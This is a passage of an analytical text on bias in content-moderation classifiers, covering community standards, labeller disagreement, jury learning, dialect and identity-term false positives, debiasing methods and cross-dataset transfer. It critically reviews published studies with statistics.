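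If A has 80% of the traffic, a text-only classifier does best by always removing the sentence. Its overall error rate falls to 26%, but it is still wrong 90% of the time in B. Training on pooled data can therefore impose the larger community's standard on the smaller one while the average results look acceptable.

Real comments usually contain some clues about where they come from, so a text-only classifier may do better than this. Short comments such as "thank you" contain hardly any.

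### Whether a local standard is a bias

Community A's moderators may argue that their classifier isn't biased, because they wanted a tool that applies A's standards and it doesn't matter that community B would keep comments that A removes. This argument is sound if the classifier is used only in A, the moderators represent the views of A's members, the standards don't change and the moderators agree with each other.

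Classifiers are sometimes used outside the community they were trained on. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, point out that the New York Times was moderating comments with the Perspective API, which came partly from a project on Wikipedia's talk pages. Community A's moderators can answer that this is a reason not to reuse a local classifier, rather than not to train one. That is a good answer until they publish the model or the data, after which they no longer control who uses it. The risk also depends on the label, since personal attacks break a norm nearly everywhere on Reddit but thank-you comments break one only in some places.

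It is harder to show that moderators represent members' views. Binns and colleagues note that Reddit's moderators may be self-appointed, while Wikipedia chooses its own through a partly democratic process. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a macro norm against abusing or criticising moderators, and most of the comments removed under it came from members unhappy with moderators' decisions. A classifier trained on such removals could learn to hide complaints about moderation.

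In the moderators' defence, they are usually regulars of the community, and members who dislike their decisions can start another subreddit. Many members may also be glad that the ruder complaints are removed. But a moderation log can't show whether members agree with the removals, because it records only the moderators' decisions. To find out, a team could ask a random sample of members to judge some of the removed comments.

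Standards also change. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. They found 2,691 cases in which the mix of rule types changed by at least half from one archived page to the next. Rules about staying on topic and about harassment were the most stable, and rules about enforcement changed the most.

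These figures are a rough guide to changes in moderation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) sorted the rules into types and matched the majority of human coders on only 67% of a test sample. Some apparent changes may therefore be rules that were merely reworded but that the model put into a different type. Moderators can also become stricter without editing a rule, as Gazzetta's moderators did during violent events.

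When a community's standards change, the classifier can be retrained on recent moderation decisions. This works as long as people keep making those decisions. If the classifier removes comments that nobody reviews, those removals also enter the log, and retraining on them would teach it the old standard again.

### When moderators disagree

Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million logged moderation actions on 3.7 million comments. Of these actions, 13.5% were part of disputes, in which moderators or bots reversed each other. Each dispute includes at least two actions, so disputes affected at most about 8% of the comments.

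Most disputes seem to be people correcting bots, since only 8% began and ended with a human decision. However, the paper reports that 54% of the disputed actions were in cases without any bot. Both figures can be right only if the cases without a bot had, on average, about 14 times as many actions as the rest. That seems unlikely, so it is unclear how often people disagreed with each other.

When a person corrects a bot, the moderators may still share a standard that the bot applied badly, and the last human decision is a sensible label. Disputes between human moderators are a bigger problem for the argument. In 11,587 pairs of opposite human decisions, the moderator who reversed the decision had held the role an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues see this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones, which would make the later decision the better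 label. But 51 days is a small difference between people who may have moderated for years, and senior moderators may simply have more power to insist on their view.

Disagreement also depends on the rule. Among cases with a known reason, trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed ones and 5% of the undisputed ones. Moderators have to guess a user's intentions to recognise trolling, whereas they can easily check whether a comment meets a minimum length.

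Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half of the cases were disputed, and the moderators' final decisions in each half were split evenly between approvals and removals. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to predict the final decision. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the models.

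| Type of case | GPT-5 mini (2025) | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Qwen3 32B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Undisputed, a bot involved | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Disputed, a human overruled a bot | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5 when both outcomes are equally common, so even the best score is poor. Compared with undisputed human decisions, the models did worse on disputes between people but nearly as well on cases where a human had overruled a bot. The latter result fits the idea that many of the bots' removals were plain mistakes.

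The comparison between types is rough because approvals and removals were balanced within the disputed and undisputed halves but not necessarily within each type. For example, if nearly all undisputed bot decisions were removals, that alone could lower macro-F1.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. But the models didn't see the conversation or the user's history, so some cases may be hard only because that context was missing. The models in the table are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Still, no model can agree with both moderators when they would decide the same case differently.

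All 24 subreddits had opted in to publishing their logs, and each needed at least 250 disputed cases that ended in approval and 250 that ended in removal. Quieter communities may have fewer disputes. But the logs probably miss much disagreement, because a moderator who would have decided differently may never look at a comment a colleague has already handled.

### Labels from men and labels from women

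Hired labellers can also have different standards, and averaging their judgements hides this. Binns and colleagues looked for such differences in the toxicity ratings of 100,000 Wikipedia talk page comments, each rated by ten workers. On average, the women rated comments as slightly less toxic than the men did, and agreed with each other slightly less (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, against 0.49 for the men).

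For each comment rated by both women and men, the researchers drew ten of the women's ratings at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did the same with the men's ratings and with a balanced mix. They repeated this ten times for each group, trained a simple word-based classifier on each set of labels, and tested it on new comments labelled in the same three ways. The table leaves out the balanced test labels.

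| Training labels | Recall, women's labels | Recall, men's labels | False positive rate, women's labels | False positive rate, men's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Balanced | 45.2% | 49.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's figures show that the classifiers mainly missed more of the comments that women found toxic. Recall is about four percentage points lower on the women's labels, while the false positive rates differ by at most 0.3 points. The paper instead describes the classifiers as unfair to women because they produced more false positives on women's labels, and so flagged more speech that women didn't find offensive.

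Training on women's labels instead of men's raised recall on women's labels only from 42.0% to 42.7%. The gap in recall between men's and women's labels may partly reflect noisier test labels for women. Fewer women than men had rated each comment, so the ten draws often repeated the same few women, and an average of few opinions is harder to predict. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that men's standards had shaped the classifier.

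A moderation team can still use its method to learn whose judgements a classifier matches. The team would test the classifier separately on labels from each group, for example senior and junior moderators, or moderators and members. This test doesn't show how errors affect the people who write the comments, such as speakers of a dialect that the labellers misread.

### Predicting each labeller

When several people label the same post, developers usually train the model on the majority vote. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each person's label. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labelled the posts for hate speech, at least three per post.

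Their best design had one shared BERT model (2018) that turned a post into a list of numbers, and 18 small output layers, one for each labeller. Training compared each layer's output only with its own labeller's labels. The label for each new post came from a vote across all 18 outputs, including those for labellers who had never seen the post.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
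|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each labeller | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per labeller | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model had the best F1 and took only slightly longer to train than the ordinary one. But its recall was about nine points lower, so some of the gain may come from flagging fewer posts. The separate models did badly because each learned from only one person's labels.

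A clearer benefit is that the outputs show where people are likely to disagree. If a share s of the outputs label a post "hateful", their variance is s × (1 − s), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance matched the labellers' actual disagreement more closely than two standard measures of model uncertainty did. It averaged 0.049 on posts the model classified correctly and 0.170 on those it misclassified. A site could therefore send posts with split outputs to a moderator.

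The method needs enough labels from each person. On Reddit comments labelled for six emotions by 82 people, it beat the ordinary model on only two emotions. When the data was limited to the 53 people who each gave more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although the ranges over repeated runs mostly overlapped.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, deal with sparse labels by grouping labellers who tend to agree. They measure agreement between each pair on the texts both have judged, form a few groups (usually three), and train a model to predict each group's label. On 13 hate speech datasets, a shared model with an output for each group averaged a macro-F1 of 73.9%, compared with 61.2% for training on majority votes.

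Much of that gain comes from two datasets on which ordinary training seems to have failed. On the Gab posts, its macro-F1 was 47.4%, about what a program that flags nothing would get. On the Zulu dataset it was 21.0%, close to the score for giving every text the same label. Without these two datasets, the average gain falls from about 13 points to 6.

Grouping labellers also helped less than the average suggests. Seven of the 13 datasets had so few labellers that each formed a group alone. On the other six, the shared model averaged 72.1% with one output per group and 71.5% with one per labeller, and grouping improved the score on only three. The main advantage of grouping is that the model needs only a few outputs for a dataset with hundreds of labellers.

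Both studies keep the minority's views during training, but use the majority of the predicted labels to decide which comments to flag.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people who run a site choose whose views count. The dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) by five of 17,280 people. When a rating of 1 or more counted as toxic, two people rating the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 36% of the time.

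Like a film recommendation system, the model predicts the rating that each person would give. It bases the prediction on the text of the comment and on what it has learnt about each rater and about groups such as women or conservatives. The site specifies the make-up of a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

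As an invented example, suppose a model predicts that members of a targeted group would rate a comment 1.6 and everyone else would rate it 0.8. A 12-member jury with two members of the group gives an average of (2 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.8) / 12 = 0.93, so the comment is acceptable. A jury with six gives 1.2, so it is toxic. The decision changes because the jury's composition changes, even though the predicted ratings are the same.

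The model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one score per comment. A version given only each rater's groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual raters. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the error in predicting the average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

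Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators, mainly from Discord and Reddit, to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors in the original data. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters.

The choice of jurors may not explain all of those changes. The jury system is a different and more accurate model, so a jury with the same make-up as the original raters would probably have changed some decisions too. The study also doesn't show whether the changed decisions would suit a real community better, since the platform was imaginary.

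Jury learning requires a record of who labelled each item and, if jurors are chosen by group, of those people's personal characteristics. Some of these characteristics, such as sexual orientation, are sensitive, and an attacker might recover them from the data or the model. The dataset may also have too few members of a group to fill the requested jury seats. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of seats for this reason, and their test data contained only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

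Someone must also choose the jury, and that person could leave out the people a decision affects most, or pick jurors with racist views. A platform might also blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries, which lets people challenge the platform's choice of jury but leaves that choice with the platform.

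A single community could adapt the idea without collecting demographic data, because its log records which moderator took each action. It could train one output per moderator and give each moderator a seat. But most comments have only one moderator's decision. If one moderator works nights and another handles the political threads, their removal rates may differ because they saw different comments. Having several moderators independently judge the same few hundred comments would show how far their standards differ.

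## Unequal errors across social groups and dialects

A classifier can agree closely with its labellers overall and still flag harmless comments far more often when they mention gay people, or when the writer uses a dialect the labellers don't speak. These errors can come from the words in the training examples, from the labels or from gaps in the data.

If words for a social group appear mostly in abusive examples, a classifier treats them as evidence of abuse, as happened with the sports words in the tweets about football commentators. The people whose posts it wrongly blocks are often the targets of that abuse. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe toxicity classifiers that labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

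Labellers may also misread a dialect, or a slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed for use among themselves. Many African Americans, though not all, speak African American English (AAE), as do some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although AAE speakers understand both sentences as harmless. If the labels contain this mistake, a classifier that reproduces them perfectly will make it too.

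Finally, a group may be nearly absent from the data. Most of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset attack Muslims, and hardly any of its tweets contain the n-word. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, suspect that this is why a classifier trained on the dataset labeled at most 0.3% of new tweets racist. A site that relied on this classifier would give Black users little protection. A forum with few Black members could easily produce a similar dataset.

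### The gap in false positive rates

For two groups A and B, the gap in false positive rates is

gap = P(flagged | acceptable, A) − P(flagged | acceptable, B).

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are by speakers of a minority dialect, and 10% of the comments in each group break the rules. The forum replaces its old classifier with a new one. Both miss 330 of the 1,000 violations, but they flag different acceptable comments. (These counts are invented.)

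| Writers | Acceptable comments | Wrongly flagged by the old classifier | Wrongly flagged by the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority dialect | 900 | 180 (20%) | 225 (25%) |
| Everyone else | 8,100 | 810 (10%) | 405 (5%) |
| Gap | | 10 points | 20 points |

The old classifier makes 1,320 errors and the new one makes 960, so accuracy rises from 86.8% to 90.4%, but the gap between dialect speakers and everyone else doubles. Dialect speakers write only one in ten comments, so the improvement for everyone else outweighs the harm to them in overall accuracy. A team that compared only accuracy would choose the new classifier.

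Separate accuracy figures for each group can also mislead. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets correctly, and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. But among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it called 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. These figures imply that the workers had labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier could get most of them right by calling nearly all of them offensive.

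Wrongly flagging a comment can do harm even if nobody removes it. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Twitter employees, describes the risk that the platform's abuse model would make posts from marginalised groups less visible.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), the best-known early attempt to reduce identity-term bias, Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

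Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms. They assumed that published articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. If they had added only long harmless passages, the classifier could still have treated "gay" as a strong sign of toxicity in short comments.

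To test the result, they filled about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and summed the absolute differences from the overall rate. With the chosen passages, the total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 (29%). With 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, it was 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.959.

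A single model can't produce a total of 74, because the difference for each term is at most 1. Dixon and colleagues trained each model ten times, and the totals probably add up the results from all ten. If so, the rate for an average term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the additions and 11 afterwards, so most of the bias remained. The test sentences were artificial, so the effect on real comments may differ.

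### African American English in five Twitter datasets

Identity-term bias affects comments about a group, whoever writes them. Davidson and colleagues instead studied how classifiers treat the language a group uses. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets: the Waseem and Hovy data, Waseem's partly relabelled extension of it, the data from Founta and others, a harassment dataset by Golbeck and others, and the same 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues used.

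They then ran the classifiers on tweets by two groups of users. An automatic tool had classified the first group's language as typical of Black Americans and the second group's as typical of white Americans. The first group had written 1.1 million tweets and the second 14.5 million. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier put in one of its negative classes.

| Training data | Class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
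|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| The 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |

These are not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in how often people wrote abuse. Some could also come from a few words, since a common spelling of the n-word occurred in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones.

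Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the differences shrank, and some reversed. One difference that grew was in tweets containing the b-word. The classifier trained on Founta's data labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. But it labeled nearly all the rest abusive in both groups, so a site that removed both hateful and abusive tweets would have treated the two groups almost identically for tweets containing that word.

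Even so, at the rates Davidson and colleagues report, the n-word and the b-word account for only about 3 of the roughly 15 percentage points in the overall difference. This classifier labeled 28.9% of all Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of all white-aligned tweets hateful or abusive. The rest of the difference must come mainly from other features of the tweets, which the study didn't identify.

### What inferred dialect can't show

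Davidson and colleagues and Sap and colleagues both used a 2016 dialect tool that learnt from 60 million tweets and US census data which words are typical of areas with different populations. Its output is a poor guide to a person's race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between its African American English (AAE) score and Twitter users' self-reported race. Many people also switch between dialects, so a study that keeps only users who write consistently in one dialect leaves them out.

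The way the tool selects tweets could also exaggerate the gap for Black users in general. If the tool uses the n-word as a sign of AAE and the classifier uses it as a sign of abuse, the tool will select the tweets that the classifier flags.

Tests based on self-reported race avoid this problem. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the 25,000 tweets gave the "offensive" class an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones, a ratio of 2.1. The difference was smaller but still present between users who said they were African American and those who said they were white, with averages of 20.0% and 13.5%, a ratio of 1.5. A smaller ratio would be expected because many tweets by African Americans aren't in AAE.

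### Telling labellers the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labellers judge AAE differently when they know it is AAE. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text. Others also saw the likely dialect, as a hint of the author's race. A third group was told to think about the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings in each condition. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

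| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about the author made workers less likely to call a tweet offensive, although the effect of dialect on their own sense of offence was not statistically significant. The wording of the question had a larger effect. Among workers who saw only the text, the share of "yes" answers was almost 16 points lower when the question was whether the tweet offended them rather than whether it could offend anyone.

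The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were better. Three quarters of the workers were white, some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and no AAE speakers separately checked the labels. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on classifier errors is unknown.

### Comparing the remedies

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to reduce dialect bias, using 86,000 tweets from Founta's dataset and the language model RoBERTa (2019).

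Filtering keeps only part of the training data. The AFLite method discards tweets that very simple classifiers get right, on the assumption that such tweets contain misleading shortcuts. DataMaps tracks the model's confidence in the correct label during training. It can keep the "hard" tweets, for which confidence stays low, or the "ambiguous" ones, for which confidence varies. Each filtered set contained a third of the original tweets.

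Debiased training keeps all the data but adds a second model that is given only the dialect scores. Training the two models together encourages the main model to rely on information other than dialect. Developers then discard the second model.

Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets by having GPT-3 (2020) rewrite African American English tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets. The table includes a second test, on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race.

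| Training data or method | F1 on toxic tweets | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Flagged, white users | Flagged, African American users | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 92.3% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 92.3% | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 92.2% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 91.9% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
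| Ambiguous third | 92.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 92.6% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6% | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures of bias. Its lower F1 isn't necessarily a drawback, because the test labels contain the same bias that the method is meant to remove. Training on the hard third lowered the false positive rate on AAE tweets by three points but barely changed the difference between users, because the model also flagged fewer tweets by white users. With the ambiguous third, accuracy rose from 94.21% to 94.33% and the difference from 5.37 to 5.42 points. Changes that small may be chance, since even training on a random third moved the difference by 0.4 points.

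Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The relabelling was only a demonstration, however, and the paper warns against using it in practice. A rewrite can remove an insult along with the dialect. The paper instead recommends that AAE speakers label the data, which would avoid this problem but cost much more.

None of the methods did much to stop the model from flagging harmless uses of slurs. The results imply that only about 14 of the 553 test tweets containing slurs or similar words for minorities were labeled "non-toxic". The original model flagged 12 of these, and the best method still flagged 10. With so few harmless uses in the data, a model has little chance to learn to recognize them.

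Adding examples could fill that gap, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. Dixon and colleagues' results suggest that it helps with ordinary identity words, but it may not help every group equally. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, added about 30,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 posts and found large differences in performance between target groups. Simple methods of altering existing posts sometimes worked better than generating new ones with a language model.

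Reweighting could make harmless tweets in AAE count more in training. Zhou and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which reweighting reduced racial bias somewhat, but they didn't include the method in their comparison. Reweighting can't correct a wrong label, so it seems better suited to reducing bias linked to identity words than bias against dialects that labellers misread.

### Choosing who labels

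A site can also change its training data by choosing different labellers, as Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025) recommend in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*. They analysed how 2,180 people in the United States judged whether 101 social media comments were harmful. Religious and party affiliation influenced the judgements most, ahead of political ideology and identities such as age, gender and race. A team that balances its labellers only by race and gender may therefore miss the largest differences in judgement.

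Some researchers argue that no set of labellers is neutral, so a community should deliberately choose labellers who reflect its users. This would suit a forum whose members largely agree. But if 5% of users belong to a minority and the labelling team has the same make-up, the majority's labellers will nearly always outvote the minority's, and the majority's reading of the minority's dialect will become the label. Their study measured who gives which labels and didn't train classifiers on altered data, so it can't show whether the proposal narrows the gap in errors between groups.

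Choosing labellers for their expertise has had mixed results. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled Waseem's dataset, but the classifier trained on it flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### Whether the gaps persist in language models

Reclaimed slurs were hard for the older classifiers. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, cites an earlier test in which the toxicity classifier Detoxify had an F1 of 0.25 on posts with reclaimed slurs by members of the group and 0.59 on posts by outsiders. Members' posts are less often harmful, which tends to lower F1 and may explain part of the difference.

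Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. For each slur, six to nine members of the group it targets judged whether a moderation model should report each of 100 posts, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of "yes" answers by an average of 0.42 for an author from the group and 0.14 for an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these posts roughly as if outsiders had written them. For the other two slurs, the assumed author made little difference to this gap.

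Perspective is now being retired, and sites are turning to language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same posts to test four general models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Gemma 2 (2024), and four built for moderation. The models' agreement with the majority of the labellers ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, on which no model exceeded 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

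Chance and Chang conclude that the models serve Black users worst. They may be right, but the labels are a weak basis for the comparison. Chance and colleagues measured how well the labellers agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models did worst on the n-word, where the labellers agreed no better than chance, and even a perfect reader couldn't reliably predict the majority label.

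Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models and worsened others. ShieldGemma (2024) improved most, with F1 on reclaimed uses rising from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the gain came from more lenient scoring overall, which also makes the model more likely to miss real abuse.

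*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested models on emotion detection, a task related to moderation. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American English (AAE) texts than in others. GPT-4o mini (2024) failed to detect joy in AAE texts at least 3.5 times as often as in other texts. A moderation model that mistakes friendly remarks for angry ones would probably flag them more often too, though the study didn't test that.

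Some language groups also get less protection from abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which models select tweets for human reviewers. At the staffing levels platforms reported, the system meaningfully reduced exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. The difference reflects the number of reviewers and tweets as well as detection quality.

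Unequal errors have thus persisted from word-based classifiers to language models, at least those up to 2024. The studies of slurs and dialect didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which may interpret context much better. Even a better model can't determine whether the author of a short post belongs to the group unless the site provides that information.

### When the community's name helps

A subreddit's name is one clue to who is speaking, and a site can supply it without collecting anyone's race or sexuality. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, tested this clue on 39,811 Reddit comments containing slurs. Labellers had judged 51% of the comments derogatory and only 553 reclaimed. BERT (2018) misclassified 47.2% of the reclaimed uses as derogatory when given only the text, and 39.6% when also given the subreddit's name.

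The subreddit's name helps when it shows which meaning a word has. In a subreddit for trans people, a member may jokingly use a slur to describe themselves, while in r/Honda the same word can be short for "transmission". Across all the comments, adding the subreddit's name corrected 765 false positives but caused 480 new ones.

Giving a classifier the subreddit's name can also make it miss abuse. Someone may enter a supportive subreddit to insult its members, and a classifier that has learnt to expect friendly uses there may miss the insult. With the name, BERT caught 599 derogatory comments that it had missed without it, but missed 587 that it had caught. The total hardly changed, but the gains and losses may have affected different people. Many of the newly caught comments came from hostile subreddits. Kurrek and colleagues don't say where the newly missed ones were, but if most were in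 supportive subreddits, the members there lost protection.

Who labels the comments also affects what BERT learns about slurs. The labellers in this dataset applied one standard to every subreddit, so BERT could learn that a slur in a hostile community is usually an attack. If that community's own moderators leave slurs online, BERT would learn the opposite from their moderation log.

A site can guard against both problems by running the classifier with and without the name and sending a comment to a person when the two decisions differ. In this dataset, people would have had to review about 6% of the comments.

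## How classifiers perform in other communities

Moderators with few labels of their own may want to use a classifier trained on another community. Researchers usually check whether this works by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. These tests cover only part of the internet because most datasets come from a few places. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that most of the work concerned English and a single platform.

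### Reading a train-on-one, test-on-another table

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck fine-tuned BERT (2018) on each of four Twitter datasets and tested every classifier on all four. They reduced each dataset's labels to "abusive" and "acceptable" to make the datasets comparable. OLID, the only dataset not described above, has 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

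| Training data | Share abusive | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on the 25,000 tweets | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | 87.6% | 53.0% | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| The 25,000 tweets | 77% | 69.3% | 93.5% | 91.6% | 68.5% |
| Founta | 32% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 74.5% |
| OLID | 33% | 62.7% | 73.1% | 91.6% | 77.4% |

The classifier trained on Founta's tweets scores 93.4% on its own data and 74.5% on OLID, a drop of 19 points. Most of the drop occurs because OLID is harder to classify: even a classifier trained on OLID scores 77.4% on it, only three points higher. That classifier scores 91.6% on Founta's tweets, because they are easier.

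A moderation team should therefore compare a borrowed classifier with one trained locally, which means reading down a column of the table rather than along a row. By that comparison, the Waseem and Hovy classifier is the worst choice for each of the other datasets. It had little chance to learn about most kinds of abuse, because its training data had the topic bias described earlier and nearly all the abusive examples were sexist. Only 17 racist tweets were still available when Swamy and colleagues collected the data.

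A borrowed classifier may perform differently from a local one because the communities differ in language, standards or the prevalence of violations, the three kinds of shift described at the start. Even measuring the gap between the two classifiers doesn't identify the cause.

### Relabelling a sample to separate the causes

To separate language from standards, a team can have the source community's labellers judge a sample of comments from the target community. Suppose a classifier trained in community A goes to community B, and moderators from both label the same comments from B. (These numbers are invented.)

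| Comments from | Labels by | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's moderators | 80% | 5% |
| B | A's moderators | 70% | 6% |
| B | B's moderators | 50% | 10% |

Recall falls by 30 points. Ten are lost when only the comments change, which suggests unfamiliar language or topics. The other 20 are lost when only the judges change, so they come from B's different standard. Training on more of B's comments, labelled by A's rules, could recover at most the first ten points, and recovering the rest would require labels that follow B's standard.

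Precision also depends on prevalence. If 10% of comments in A and 2% of comments in B break the rules, the classifier's precision is 64% in A and 9% in B. If violations were as common in B as in A, its precision in B would be 36%. The drop from 64% to 36% is therefore due to the classifier's higher error rates in B, and the further drop to 9% is due to violations being rarer there.

The division is approximate, since the two groups of moderators count different comments as violations. A's moderators may also misread B's slang, so someone from B should explain it without judging whether the comment is a violation. Stratified sampling, described earlier for audits, reduces the number of labels the test needs.

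### What earlier comparisons found

Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abuse transfer better. Their evidence is thin, because only one of the four datasets had an unusually large share. The classifier trained on it did best on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but it did no better than the OLID classifier on Founta's tweets and was six points worse than the Founta classifier on OLID. An earlier comparison they cite found a similar pattern with two other datasets, in which 57% and 63% of examples were abusive.

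Datasets differ in many ways besides their class ratio, so a better test changes the ratio within one dataset. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko varied the ratio in their Wikipedia training comments, macro-F1 on tweets barely changed. Shared content may better explain how well classifiers transfer between datasets. Searching Founta's tweets for the terms OLID's creators used returned about 6,600 matches, and classifiers trained on either dataset performed well on the other.

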